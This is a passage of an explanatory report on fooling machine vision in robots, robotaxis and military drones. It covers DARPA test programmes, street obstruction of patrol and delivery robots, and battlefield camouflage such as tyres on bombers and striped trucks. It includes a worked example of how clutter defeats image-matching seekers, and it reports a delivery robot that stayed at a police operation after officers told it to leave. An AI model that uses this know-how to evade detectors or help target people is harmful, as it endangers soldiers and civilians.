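The US military has funded work on these problems through its research agency, DARPA. DARPA (2019) announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme to develop defences against broad categories of attack instead of specific known ones. DARPA (2021) presented Armory, a testbed in which researchers can try their defences against known attacks. Armory is built on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. The programme's web page, *GARD*, also lists APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches against object detectors, and training material from Google.

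GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 financial year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for it for that year and nothing for 2025. DARPA's Matt Turek said GARD had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. However, the public results are mostly tools for testing defences, not a general defence that a manufacturer could install.

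DARPA's newer programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), tests whole machines by attacking them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month series of exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in battlefield conditions. DARPA is running them because evidence is lacking, much as it is for commercial cars. Its *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown.

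The red team must also consider several sensors at once, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). In one of the questions, a bidder describes the test machines as a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras.

SABER was still under way in late 2026 and had apparently produced no public test results. In February, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. In May, Kitware (2026), a US software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work should continue until about spring 2028.

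### Stopping, slowing down or handing over

A robot that can't restore its camera view may hit somebody if it carries on, but if it always stops, an attacker can easily halt it by interfering with the camera.

Minority Reports, an earlier certified defence, declines to answer when it detects a patch. Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can keep it from ever answering by showing it a patch continually. They therefore designed PatchCleanser to always return an answer, because a fully driverless car has nobody to take over. But giving no answer is sometimes better, because a classifier forced to choose a label can only guess if the lens is covered.

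| Response to poor sight | If the camera really is blocked | If the alarm is false or someone provoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Avoids a collision in most places, but the work ends | Anyone with a bag or a bright lamp can halt the robot |
| Slow down | Works if some sight or another sensor remains | The robot loses time but keeps working |
| Hand over to a person | Works if the person can see and has time to react | Each alarm uses staff time |
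| Carry on | May hit a person or miss an intruder | Nothing is lost |

Slowing down is often a good compromise for mild soiling. A machine is safe from hitting a stationary object if it can stop within the distance at which it still detects that object reliably. Rearranging the earlier formula for braking distance, which ignores reaction time, gives

highest safe speed = √(2 × deceleration × detection distance)

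If a film on the lens reduces a car's reliable detection distance to 10 m, and the car can brake at 6 m/s², it should drive no faster than 11 m/s, or about 39 km/h. At 2.5 m, the limit is 20 km/h. Under this rule, the car slows gradually as its detection distance shrinks, and a false alarm only delays it. But the rule requires a good estimate of how far the camera can still see, and the percentage of dirty pixels doesn't provide one.

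In a robot run by a vision-language-action model, the separate camera check must also be able to override the model's movement commands. Otherwise the robot could detect mud on its lens and keep driving.

Handing control to a person works only if the warning comes early enough. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 m every second, so it covers about 140 m if the driver needs five seconds to take control. Warnings as late as those in the Tesla crashes don't give the driver that much time. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a remote operator who takes over a patrol robot sees the same muddy image that the software received, unless the robot has a second camera or someone wipes the lens.

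## What happens when people obstruct security and delivery robots?

People who interfere with robots in the street mostly kick them, tip them over or stand in their way. A few have covered or smeared the sensors. News reports describe tarpaulins, traffic cones and spray paint, but no computed patterns or lasers. A successful disguise would go unreported, though, so we can't tell from the news how often people try one.

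### What a patrol robot loses without its cameras

The K5, a wheeled security robot made by the Californian company Knightscope, is more than 1.5 m tall and weighs about 180 kg. It has four cameras, each able to read up to 300 number plates a minute, according to *Security robot that deterred homeless encampments in the Mission gets rebuke* (2017), a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database. It sends an alert when a trespasser or someone on a blacklist is in the area. It can also stream video of its surroundings, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

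If someone covers all four cameras, the video goes blank, and license plate reading and any visual recognition of people stop. FindLaw, a legal website, says the robot also has thermal imaging, a microphone and a receiver that identifies nearby smartphones. Sauce on a lens doesn't affect the microphone or the receiver. Guariglia (2021), in *Police Robots Are Not a Selfie Opportunity, They’re a Privacy Disaster*, quotes Knightscope as saying that the robot registers Wi-Fi devices up to nearly 500 feet (about 150 m) away. The robot also logs how long each device stays and how often it has been there recently.

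Covering a lens doesn't erase earlier recordings. *What the Watchbot Sees* describes a Knightscope robot that keeps its data for two weeks, during which police can view or download the data.

### A tarpaulin in San Francisco

In early November 2017, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal charity, began sending a K5 round its car park and the surrounding pavements. The charity's president, Jennifer Scarlett, said that within about a week some people setting up a camp had thrown a tarpaulin over the robot, knocked it over and put barbecue sauce on all its sensors.

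Many outlets repeated the story, but the versions in the AI Incident Database quote the same interview with Scarlett, so they count as one source. In another report in the database, a homeless resident partly supported the story, saying that someone had once become angry with the robot and knocked it over, and that it made a noise. That account doesn't include the tarpaulin or the sauce. Only the tarpaulin and the sauce interfered with the sensors, but they were combined with the knock, so the case can't show how a K5 copes with covered cameras alone.

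The patrols continued after the attack. On 1 December the city told the SPCA that the robot needed a permit to use the pavement, with a penalty of up to $1,000 a day, and the SPCA took it off the pavement. Morris (2017) reports in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* that, after the story spread, the SPCA received hundreds of messages inciting violence and vandalism and stopped using the robot altogether.

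### Cones on robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis run by Waymo and Cruise. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes one car whose side lights flashed orange as it stayed in place. The group had done this dozens of times. A car usually stayed stuck until someone removed the cone. Mission Local reports that, in the activists' experience, company staff could arrive within ten minutes.

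Neither company explained why a cone had this effect. A cone on the bonnet leaves most of a robotaxi's cameras clear, so blocked cameras are an unlikely cause. The software probably detected an object directly ahead, and waiting didn't clear it because the cone was on the car. Ziwen Wan, who studied open-source driving software at the University of California, Irvine, told NPR that developers make such cars as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. If that caution explains the effect, the cars may have recognised the cones correctly.

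Fortune (2023) reports that the group wanted to influence the state regulator's vote on expanding the taxi services. But in August the regulator voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry passengers at all hours.

A robot or self-driving car that stops can hinder emergency services. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations, some by blocking fire station driveways or not moving. In Arizona in 2026, a delivery robot stopped near an armed police operation and stayed after officers told it to leave, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. The officers had to change their plan for entering a house. The robot's owners said it had behaved as designed.

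### Delivery robots in 2026

About 5,000 delivery robots work in the United States, mostly without incident, according to an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). That article and Wilkins, in *Delivery Robot Companies in Trouble as Bot Become Targets for Vandalism*, describe attacks in several US and British cities. These are some of them:

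| Place | Act | Effect on sensors | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | Three men toppled a robot and slammed it on the pavement | None reported | Their video drew nearly 2.5 million views |
| Miami | A man tried to throw a robot off a bridge | None reported | No outcome reported |
| Sheffield | Someone sprayed "off our streets" on two robots | Possible, not reported | The manufacturer went to the police |
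| Los Angeles | Someone smeared a robot with faeces | Possible, not reported | A passer-by posted a photograph |
| Philadelphia | Someone wrote "destroy me plz" on a robot | Apparently none | The robot kept driving |

Most of this is ordinary vandalism, and there is no sign that the attackers were trying to mislead a detector. Paint and faeces could cover a lens, but it isn't clear from the reports whether they did.

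Other people have stopped robots without damaging them. The New York Times' *Burrito Delivered by Bot, as Long as Students Don’t Trap It* (2019) describes how students in Berkeley put a delivery robot behind a traffic barrier in 2019. A courier on an electric scooter had to rescue the food.

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor in Philadelphia, made a habit of standing in front of delivery robots for 10 or 15 minutes at a time. She told CNN that the only harm was a late lunch for some office worker. The robots detected a pedestrian and stopped, as they should. A better camera or detector would have made no difference, because any robot that reliably gives way to people is easy to hold up.

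### Who comes when a robot is stuck

Several delivery companies employ people who monitor the robots remotely and help when one has trouble. The Berkeley robots had "pilots" in Medellín, Colombia, who at first steered them entirely by remote control and later set points along their route. Daxbot, which makes robots that survey pavements, supervises them from Oregon, according to CBS News' *Whittier enlists robots to help city workers map sidewalk conditions*.

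Remote staff can choose another route or call for help, but they can't lift a robot that is lying on its side. The Business Times reports that a passer-by in Los Angeles set one upright and, three hours later, saw a man kicking the same robot on another corner. So companies also need staff nearby, like the courier in Berkeley and the teams that removed the cones.

With that support, a person who blocks a delivery robot usually only delays it. A delay matters more for a security robot, because it guards nothing in the meantime. How much an intruder gains depends on whether a guard notices the loss of video and how soon someone arrives. After the San Francisco case, Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, said the robots were for monitoring, to help human staff do their jobs, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. But a customer that buys the robot to save on guards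 has fewer people to send when it is obstructed.

### A second robot as witness

Hollister, California, deployed Daxbots on 27 May 2026 to check its pavements for accessibility. Soon afterwards, police received reports of two attacks. CBS News' *California pair accused of hitting, pouring beer on robots analyzing sidewalks* reports that surveillance footage showed a cyclist stop and knock a robot onto its side. In the other incident, a man appeared to hit one robot and then approached a second, which recorded him. He hit that one too and poured a liquid, probably beer, over it.

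Police arrested two men the following Sunday, but the police chief said the arrests followed unrelated incidents. Officers suspected one man of resisting arrest and the other of carrying a dagger, and only later identified both as suspects in the robot cases. The recording from the robot's camera may have helped police identify them, though CBS News doesn't say so.

The case does show a practical limit on blinding a robot by hand, because a person has to walk up to it first, usually in view of its cameras. A second robot can also record what happens after the first can no longer see. According to Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US*, Starship says each of its delivery robots has 12 cameras. It also says the robots try to go around anyone who blocks them, play a message asking the person to move, and sound a siren if someone tampers with them.

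Despite such footage, the Business Times reports that arrests are few. A Philadelphia police spokesperson said that police don't know about an attack unless someone reports it, and companies often don't report them. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Ali Kashani, chief executive of the delivery company Serve Robotics, said that Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify attackers unless there is danger.

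### How often it happens and what it costs

Nobody publishes reliable statistics, so the available rates come from the companies. Kiwibot, the Berkeley operator, counted about 1,600 incidents of vandalism in its first 80,000 deliveries, or 2%. Kashani put Serve's rate in 2026 at less than 1% of 100,000 trips. Even at 1%, a robot that makes ten trips a day would have trouble about once every ten days. The two rates may not be comparable, since one company may record every kick and another only those that cause damage.

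Most of the 1,600 incidents must have done little or no lasting damage. Wilkins notes that a Kiwibot cost $2,500 and concludes that the damage adds up quickly, but if every incident had destroyed a robot, the losses would have been $4 million, or $50 for every delivery, when customers paid $2.80. Kashani said that Serve builds its robots to withstand being kicked over and that cleaners remove graffiti at night. Serve and its competitor Coco both told Semafor that attacks were not a notable cost. They have reason to play the problem down, but Serve lost more than $100 million last year on revenue of $2.7 million, so repairs are unlikely to decide its future.

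Security robots have also struggled for reasons other than sabotage. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, an investigation with the non-profit outlet Proof News, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. The customers who gave reasons mostly cited performance or money. Dublin, Ohio, said its robot had identified no criminal incidents in a downtown park, and San Antonio's airport said its K5 robot had trouble scanning badges and finding its way around.

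### The law

Deliberately damaging a robot is a crime, just as damaging other property is. In 2024, San Francisco police used California's general vandalism law to arrest a man suspected of slashing the tyres of 20 autonomous vehicles (San Francisco News, 2024).

The law is less clear on obstruction that causes no damage. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that Waymo called the cone protests "vandalism" and that the activists stayed anonymous because they didn't know whether they were breaking the law. Philadelphia police handcuffed Marvin and cited her for disorderly conduct on 14 October 2026, the date given in Head Topics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* explains that a 2020 Pennsylvania law treats delivery robots as pedestrians.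 Drivers must yield to the robots at crossings, and the robots must yield to people on foot. But Marvin had also refused repeated police orders to move, so her citation doesn't settle whether blocking a robot is itself an offence.

### Safety, surveillance and consent

The SPCA hired its robot because of car break-ins and discarded needles near its building. Scarlett said that it cost about $6 an hour to rent, less than half the city's $14 minimum wage, and that break-ins fell after it arrived, though she didn't claim that it was the cause. A case in Salem, Oregon, supports her caution. Three Daxbots patrolled a car park there until April 2026, and complaints were still "drastically down" after they had gone. The police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices were responsible.

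Cities make a stronger case for survey robots, whose output is easier to measure. Daxbot says one robot covers six to seven miles of pavement a day, while a two-person crew covers two to three. Delivery companies argue a small electric robot uses far less energy than a car carrying the same meal.

Many critics object more to the machines' cameras than to their work. Guariglia, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues that a patrol robot makes surveillance seem friendly, and that few communities have had a say in whether they want one. Guariglia also asks who decides what counts as "suspicious". A robot that flags people for wearing hoods or moving quickly could bring armed police to someone who has done nothing wrong. Homeless people near the SPCA had a similar fear and thought the robot was watching them for the police. Knightscope disputed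 press accounts that the robot was there to drive them away.

Several disputes in 2026 suggest that the complaint about consent is justified. Hollister assured residents that its robots collected no personal data, yet one of them recorded a man hitting it. In Pleasanton, another Californian city, residents petitioned for privacy rules after a resident found that there were basically none for the city's survey robots (Trujano, 2026, *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*). In Chicago, two class actions accuse Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data (CBS News, 2026, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*).

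Critics also dispute that the robots are safe. Two delivery robots shattered bus shelters in Chicago within a week in March 2026, as The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports. Coco, which operated one of them, said it was the first such collision in more than a million miles of deliveries. In an earlier survey of one alderman's constituents, a large majority opposed letting the robots onto more streets. The city's trial ends in May 2027 unless the council acts.

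## How have soldiers deceived machines that recognise targets by image?

Older missile seekers compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target, while newer drones use trained detectors like those in earlier sections. Soldiers have tried to deceive both with paint, tyres, decoys and a cardboard box. Armies rarely publish results, so most of the evidence is anecdotes, photographs and claims by the weapons' makers and users.

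### Matching a stored picture

The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reports a Ukrainian official's explanation of the Neptune, an anti-ship missile that Ukraine converted to hit land targets. Satellite navigation brings the missile to a set location, where an infrared camera looks for a match to a picture loaded before launch. Missiles of this type generally abort the attack if nothing matches. The camera emits no signal that could warn the defenders, and radio jamming doesn't affect it.

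Some drones use the same principle to find their way. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reports a Ukrainian defence adviser's warning that Russian attack drones now navigate by stored images of the terrain.

The usual measure of how well two pictures match is normalised cross-correlation. The program first subtracts each picture's average brightness from all its pixels, which leaves a positive or negative deviation for each one. It then calculates

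match score = sum of (t × v) ÷ √(sum of t² × sum of v²)

where t is a pixel's deviation in the stored picture and v is the deviation of the corresponding pixel in the camera's view. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means that the pictures are unrelated. The program repeats this for every position in the view and takes the highest score, provided it exceeds a set threshold.

Suppose the stored picture is a grid of nine cells that shows a bright aircraft from above, as a cross on dark concrete:

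| | Stored picture | Same scene, twice as bright | Dark clutter on the wings | Bright clutter on the ground as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 10, 1 | 2, 20, 2 | 1, 10, 1 | 10, 10, 1 |
| Middle row | 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20 | 1, 10, 1 | 1, 10, 1 |
| Bottom row | 1, 10, 1 | 2, 20, 2 | 1, 10, 1 | 1, 10, 10 |
| Match score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

The stored picture has an average of 6, so its bright cells deviate by +4 and its dark ones by −5. With dark clutter on the wings, the average of the view is 4 and the deviations are +6 and −3. The score is then 108 ÷ √(180 × 162) = 0.63. Doubling the brightness doesn't change the score, but changing two of the nine cells lowers it by more than a third. Changing two more nearly eliminates the match, although the fuselage is as visible as before. A real picture has many thousands of pixels, so a single tyre would hardly affect the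 score.

A trained detector can recognise an aircraft from angles missing from its training images, and it doesn't depend on any one picture. But it can fail when a target looks or moves unlike anything in those images.

### The Squad X test

The best-known example comes from Squad X, a DARPA programme. According to DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019), the programme gave infantry squads AI and autonomous systems to help them make decisions in combat. One task was to detect people approaching the squad. Phil Root, the programme's manager (DARPA, 2018), later described a test of this ability to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who included it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

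Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells how a squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* adds that the robot stood in the middle of a roundabout.

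The somersaults are the clearest evidence about the training data, because nothing hid the two Marines' bodies. They also had to come close enough to touch the robot, so distance can't explain the failure. The box and the tree partly worked as ordinary concealment, though a human guard would still have noticed a box crossing a roundabout, especially since the Marines inside were giggling.

The story shows that a detector trained mostly on walking people can miss people who move differently, but not how often. If the attempts were independent, a system that detected 31% of such intruders would still miss eight in a row 5% of the time. Some Marines shared a method, so the attempts may not have been independent, and the true detection rate could be higher than 31%. The accounts also don't include a control run in which Marines walked up normally on the same day.

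The Marines had no access to the model, but they had spent six days providing its training data, so they could guess what the data lacked. An intruder facing a commercial patrol robot would know less. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about detectors in 2026.

### Tyres on bombers

In August 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, showed bombers with unusual coverings on top. Sharper images showed that they were car or aircraft tyres. The War Zone counted at least five Tu-95 and three Tu-160 bombers with tyres on their fuselages, and some also had tyres along their wings.

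The timing suggests that the tyres were meant to confuse image-matching seekers. They appeared around the time Ukraine announced the land-attack Neptune, and earlier Ukrainian drone strikes on the base had not prompted their use. Rubber and metal warm and cool at different rates, so tyres could also break up an aircraft's outline in an infrared image. Some observers thought the tyres were physical protection.

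In a 2024 panel discussion, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising a plane from above once it had tyres on its wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but Moore described an effect on models and cited neither a Russian source nor a measurement. She was also talking about trained models, whereas the Neptune, according to the Ukrainian official, compares its view with a stored picture.

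The effect she described is plausible, since even random colours on car roofs greatly weakened detection in Woo and Lee's aerial images. But there is no public evidence that a missile ever missed or aborted because of tyres. The tyres also make work for ground crews, who must remove them before every flight and put them back afterwards, and The War Zone notes that the tyres would feed any fire a small drone started.

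### What the June 2025 raid adds

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones hidden in trucks parked nearby. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* puts the number of drones at 117. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) lists five target bases, one of which the drones never reached because the munitions exploded on the way.

The Moscow Times' *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web* (2025) describes video of drones approaching bombers at the Olenya base, where tyres covered the wings of many aircraft. At another base, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags.

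The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) says it hit 41 aircraft. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. These losses don't show that the tyres failed to deceive machines, because people were steering the drones. According to CEPA, pilots in Ukraine watched live video over Russia's own mobile phone network, and there is no direct evidence that machine vision guided the final approach.

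Software may have guided some of the drones. The SSU says it combined AI with manual control and that some drones switched to a planned route after losing their signal. Scientific American reports that the backup system was trained on images of bombers. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reports that museum aircraft provided training data.

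The raid shows only that tyres don't protect a plane from a pilot who is watching the video. Ukraine hasn't published which drones lost their signal, which aircraft they then approached, or whether those aircraft had tyres, so we can't judge whether the tyres deceived the drones that lost their signal.

### How drones home in by image

Drones that home in on targets by image are useful mainly because radio links fail. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* explained in 2024 that most drones in Ukraine were remotely piloted and depended on such links. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 m of valuable equipment. A piloted drone therefore tends to lose contact with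 its operator just before it reaches such a target.

Usually, a pilot flies the drone towards the area and picks a target on the video. When the pilot flips a switch, a square appears round the target and software on the drone takes over. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame and another flies the drone. Because the drone locks on from outside the jammed zone, it can continue without contact with the pilot.

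In this final stage, the software tracks the part of the picture that the pilot chose and doesn't need to recognise it as a truck. Paint that stops a detector from labelling the truck may therefore make no difference once the pilot has selected it. Automatic target recognition, in which the software finds and classifies targets itself, is more vulnerable to such paint.

CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in ideal conditions. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used in earlier examples, a truck 8 m long seen from the side spans 27 pixels at 300 m but only 8 at 1 km. Recognition at the longer distance probably requires a zoom lens or a sharper camera.

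According to the same study, the guidance raises the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones can now do a job that took eight or nine. These claims are roughly consistent, since a hit takes an average of 1.3 attempts at a 75% success rate and about eight at 12%. But the figures come from interviews, not controlled trials. Highly skilled pilots reportedly succeed in 30–50% of missions without such guidance, so the improvement over them is much smaller. A strike also counts as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius" of the target, whether or not it hits a chosen part.

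The gain comes largely because jamming no longer matters and pilots need less skill, so it doesn't measure how well the software copes with disguises. CSIS lists decoys and camouflage among the most pressing problems for automatic recognition, but also says AI identifies decoys and camouflaged targets that people miss. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both may be true of different disguises. The study gives no figures for either.

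### Striped trucks

In June 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks with black-and-white patterns that covered even the wheels and tyres. The War Zone identified at least two designs, one with straight zebra stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. At the time, Ukraine was attacking supply roads with the Hornet, a US-made drone that reportedly costs about $6,000. Its software can flag possible targets, and once the operator selects one, the drone strikes it without further steering, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*.

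Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the classifier's training images. The truck's score may then drop below the confidence threshold. The pattern only has to be unfamiliar, so it needn't be computed like those on vehicles in earlier sections.

Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* points out that paint may hardly affect thermal cameras and that it makes a truck easier for people to spot. Another objection is that people still approve the strikes. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises them, though some experts suspect that the Hornet can find and strike targets by itself.

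The paint can still help when a human must approve each strike. An operator who supervises several drones may look closely only at what the software flags. If the software fails to detect a striped truck, the operator may never be asked to approve a strike on it. The paint should therefore matter more when a person only confirms targets the software flags than when a pilot watches the video continuously.

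Nobody has published a comparison of how often drones hit painted and unpainted trucks on the same roads, which would settle whether the paint works. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години* reports that an open-source group located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026, but that total can't show what effect the paint had.

Much better records exist for the "dazzle" paint used on ships in the First World War to mislead submarine crews about a ship's course, but even these don't settle whether it worked. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) cites a 1918 British analysis in which submarines attacked painted ships in 1.47% of sailings and unpainted ships in 1.12%. Of the ships that torpedoes hit, 43% of the painted ones sank, compared with 54% of the others. The paint may have reduced sinkings by spoiling the crews' aim, or the two groups may have differed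 in size or route. In US records, 78 unpainted merchant ships and 18 painted ones sank, but that means little without knowing how many of each were at sea.

Russia has had some success against the Hornet, but accounts from the front credit methods other than paint. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), a Russian government newspaper, reported that a Russian artillery commander told a news agency in June that radar could detect the drones and jamming could suppress them. In October, a Ukrainian officer quoted in UNIAN's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"* agreed that the Russians had partly learned to counter the Hornet. Both men have reasons to exaggerate or play down the threat, but they are on opposite sides, and neither is reported to have mentioned paint.

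### Decoys, false identities, nets and smoke

A decoy presents a false target instead of disguising a real one. Both armies use inflatable tanks and dummy guns, according to CSIS. Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at Engels-2 and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. The War Zone considers the painted outlines an attempt to lure imaging seekers away from real targets. A flat outline has the right shape from above, so it could closely match a stored picture, but it has no height and gives off little heat of its own.

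Better recognition makes simple decoys less useful. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough and that a decoy must also imitate a real aircraft's signature and the activity around it.

Some disguises make military vehicles look civilian. Hindustan Times' *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones* reports that Ukrainian drone commanders told Reuters they had hit repainted milk trucks full of diesel and water tankers that turned out to contain petrol. Reuters couldn't verify this. If it is true, a better detector wouldn't solve the problem, because the vehicle really is a milk truck and the camera can't record what is inside.

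A net denies the camera a clear view by breaking up the target's outline and hiding details, while smoke blocks the view for as long as it lasts. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, list smoke screens among the standard countermeasures for ships but assume that they can't hide a vessel for long, which is one reason they studied computed patterns instead. Reliable public figures are lacking on how often nets or smoke make an image-guided drone miss. A net over a road or a gun can also stop a drone physically, so even a count of failed attacks wouldn't isolate the net's effect on recognition.

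### How fast each side adapts

Each pattern probably works only for a while. According to UNIAN's summary of an article in The Economist, once striped trucks are common enough, they appear in the training data and models learn to recognise them. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of the new paint, after which the Russians could change it again.

How much a disguise helps then depends on two speeds. If each new pattern works perfectly until the other side has retrained its models and installed them on its drones, and fails completely afterwards, then

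share of time protected = retraining time ÷ time between pattern changes

up to a maximum of 100%. If retraining takes two weeks and the pattern changes every four, the disguise works half the time. Moore described a much worse case for the attacker, in which retraining takes six months and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. The models would then never catch up. She wanted soldiers who notice a change to be able to label new images and start the retraining themselves.

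CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies try to shorten the delay by training small models on small sets of images and updating them often. Small models also run on cheap chips, but they may be easier to disturb. In the Győr tests with simulated mud, the smallest detectors lost the most accuracy. Brave1's spokesperson told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics, so the retraining time isn't public.

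Changing the pattern on hundreds of trucks also takes time and paint, and an old pattern may not work again if images of it remain in the training set. Painting only a few trucks takes less of both and gives the other side fewer pictures to train on, but it protects only those trucks. A human pilot can recognise a striped truck without retraining.

Retraining can also make a system flag the wrong objects. An expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that developers deliberately keep military models narrow so that a model trained to recognise military buses doesn't include school buses in the same category. A model broad enough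 to recognise every repainted army truck would probably also flag some civilian trucks on the same roads.

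## Do these weaknesses make autonomous weapons safer or more dangerous?

People can draw opposite conclusions about autonomous weapons from the same experiments because a recognition failure can either protect people or endanger them. A detector that misses a striped army truck spares its driver, but one that flags every repainted truck as a target may get a milk delivery driver killed.

The dispute concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Most of the drones in the previous section don't, because a pilot picks the target before the software takes over. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, excludes weapons that merely lock on to a chosen target but counts landmines as simple autonomous weapons because their victims set them off. Armies typically use other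 autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always under human supervision.

### Three views of the same weakness

The hopeful view is that cheap countermeasures limit such weapons and protect the people they target. Anyone who lays tyres on a bomber or paints stripes on a truck is hoping this is true. Paint costs little and needs no trained crew, so even a poor army, or civilians hunted by their own government, would have some defence. Commanders may also buy fewer weapons if they can't rely on them to find their targets. On this view, the most dangerous weapon is one that recognises people reliably, because nobody could hide from it.

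Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, draw the opposite conclusion. In the experiment behind their title, slight changes to pictures of school buses made a neural network classify them as ostriches. In another, a network classified a turtle as a rifle. A human operator would never confuse a bus with an ostrich, but a weapon that makes such errors could attack civilians or its own side, and an enemy could cause the errors on purpose. Researchers used an inexpensive projector, a camera and a computer to make a system identify a stop sign as a 30 mph speed limit sign. Because the weakness is inherent in current learning methods, Amoroso and colleagues want strict regulation and a human who can catch the errors.

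Misclassification is dangerous when a weapon mistakes something harmless for a target, as with the turtle. A bus misclassified as an ostrich is in no danger from a weapon that targets tanks. The road-sign tests described earlier suggest that false detections can be easier to cause than misses, because a false detection has to succeed only once. But this evidence comes from experiments, and there is apparently no documented case of an army tricking an enemy's autonomous weapon into striking the wrong people.

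The US Department of Defense regards deception as a manageable risk. Its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, lists spoofing and decoys as causes of failure alongside software errors and lost communications. To address these, it calls for realistic testing, limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and people who can intervene. The aim is to reduce unintended strikes to an acceptable level while still completing the mission, so the directive explicitly rejects the safest option of never firing.

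### Ten targets among a thousand people

Suppose a weapon surveys 1,000 people, of whom 10 are lawful targets. Its detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the targets, and a false alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it also flags 1% of everyone else:

targets flagged = 10 × 95% = 9.5

others flagged = 990 × 1% = 9.9

These rates look good, yet 51% of the people flagged are the wrong ones, because there are 99 times as many bystanders as targets.

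If interference cuts the sensitivity to about 50%, the detector flags 5 targets and the same 9.9 bystanders, so the share of flags that are wrong rises to 66%. But the number of bystanders in danger hasn't changed. The interference has protected four or five targets and harmed nobody else, which fits the hopeful view.

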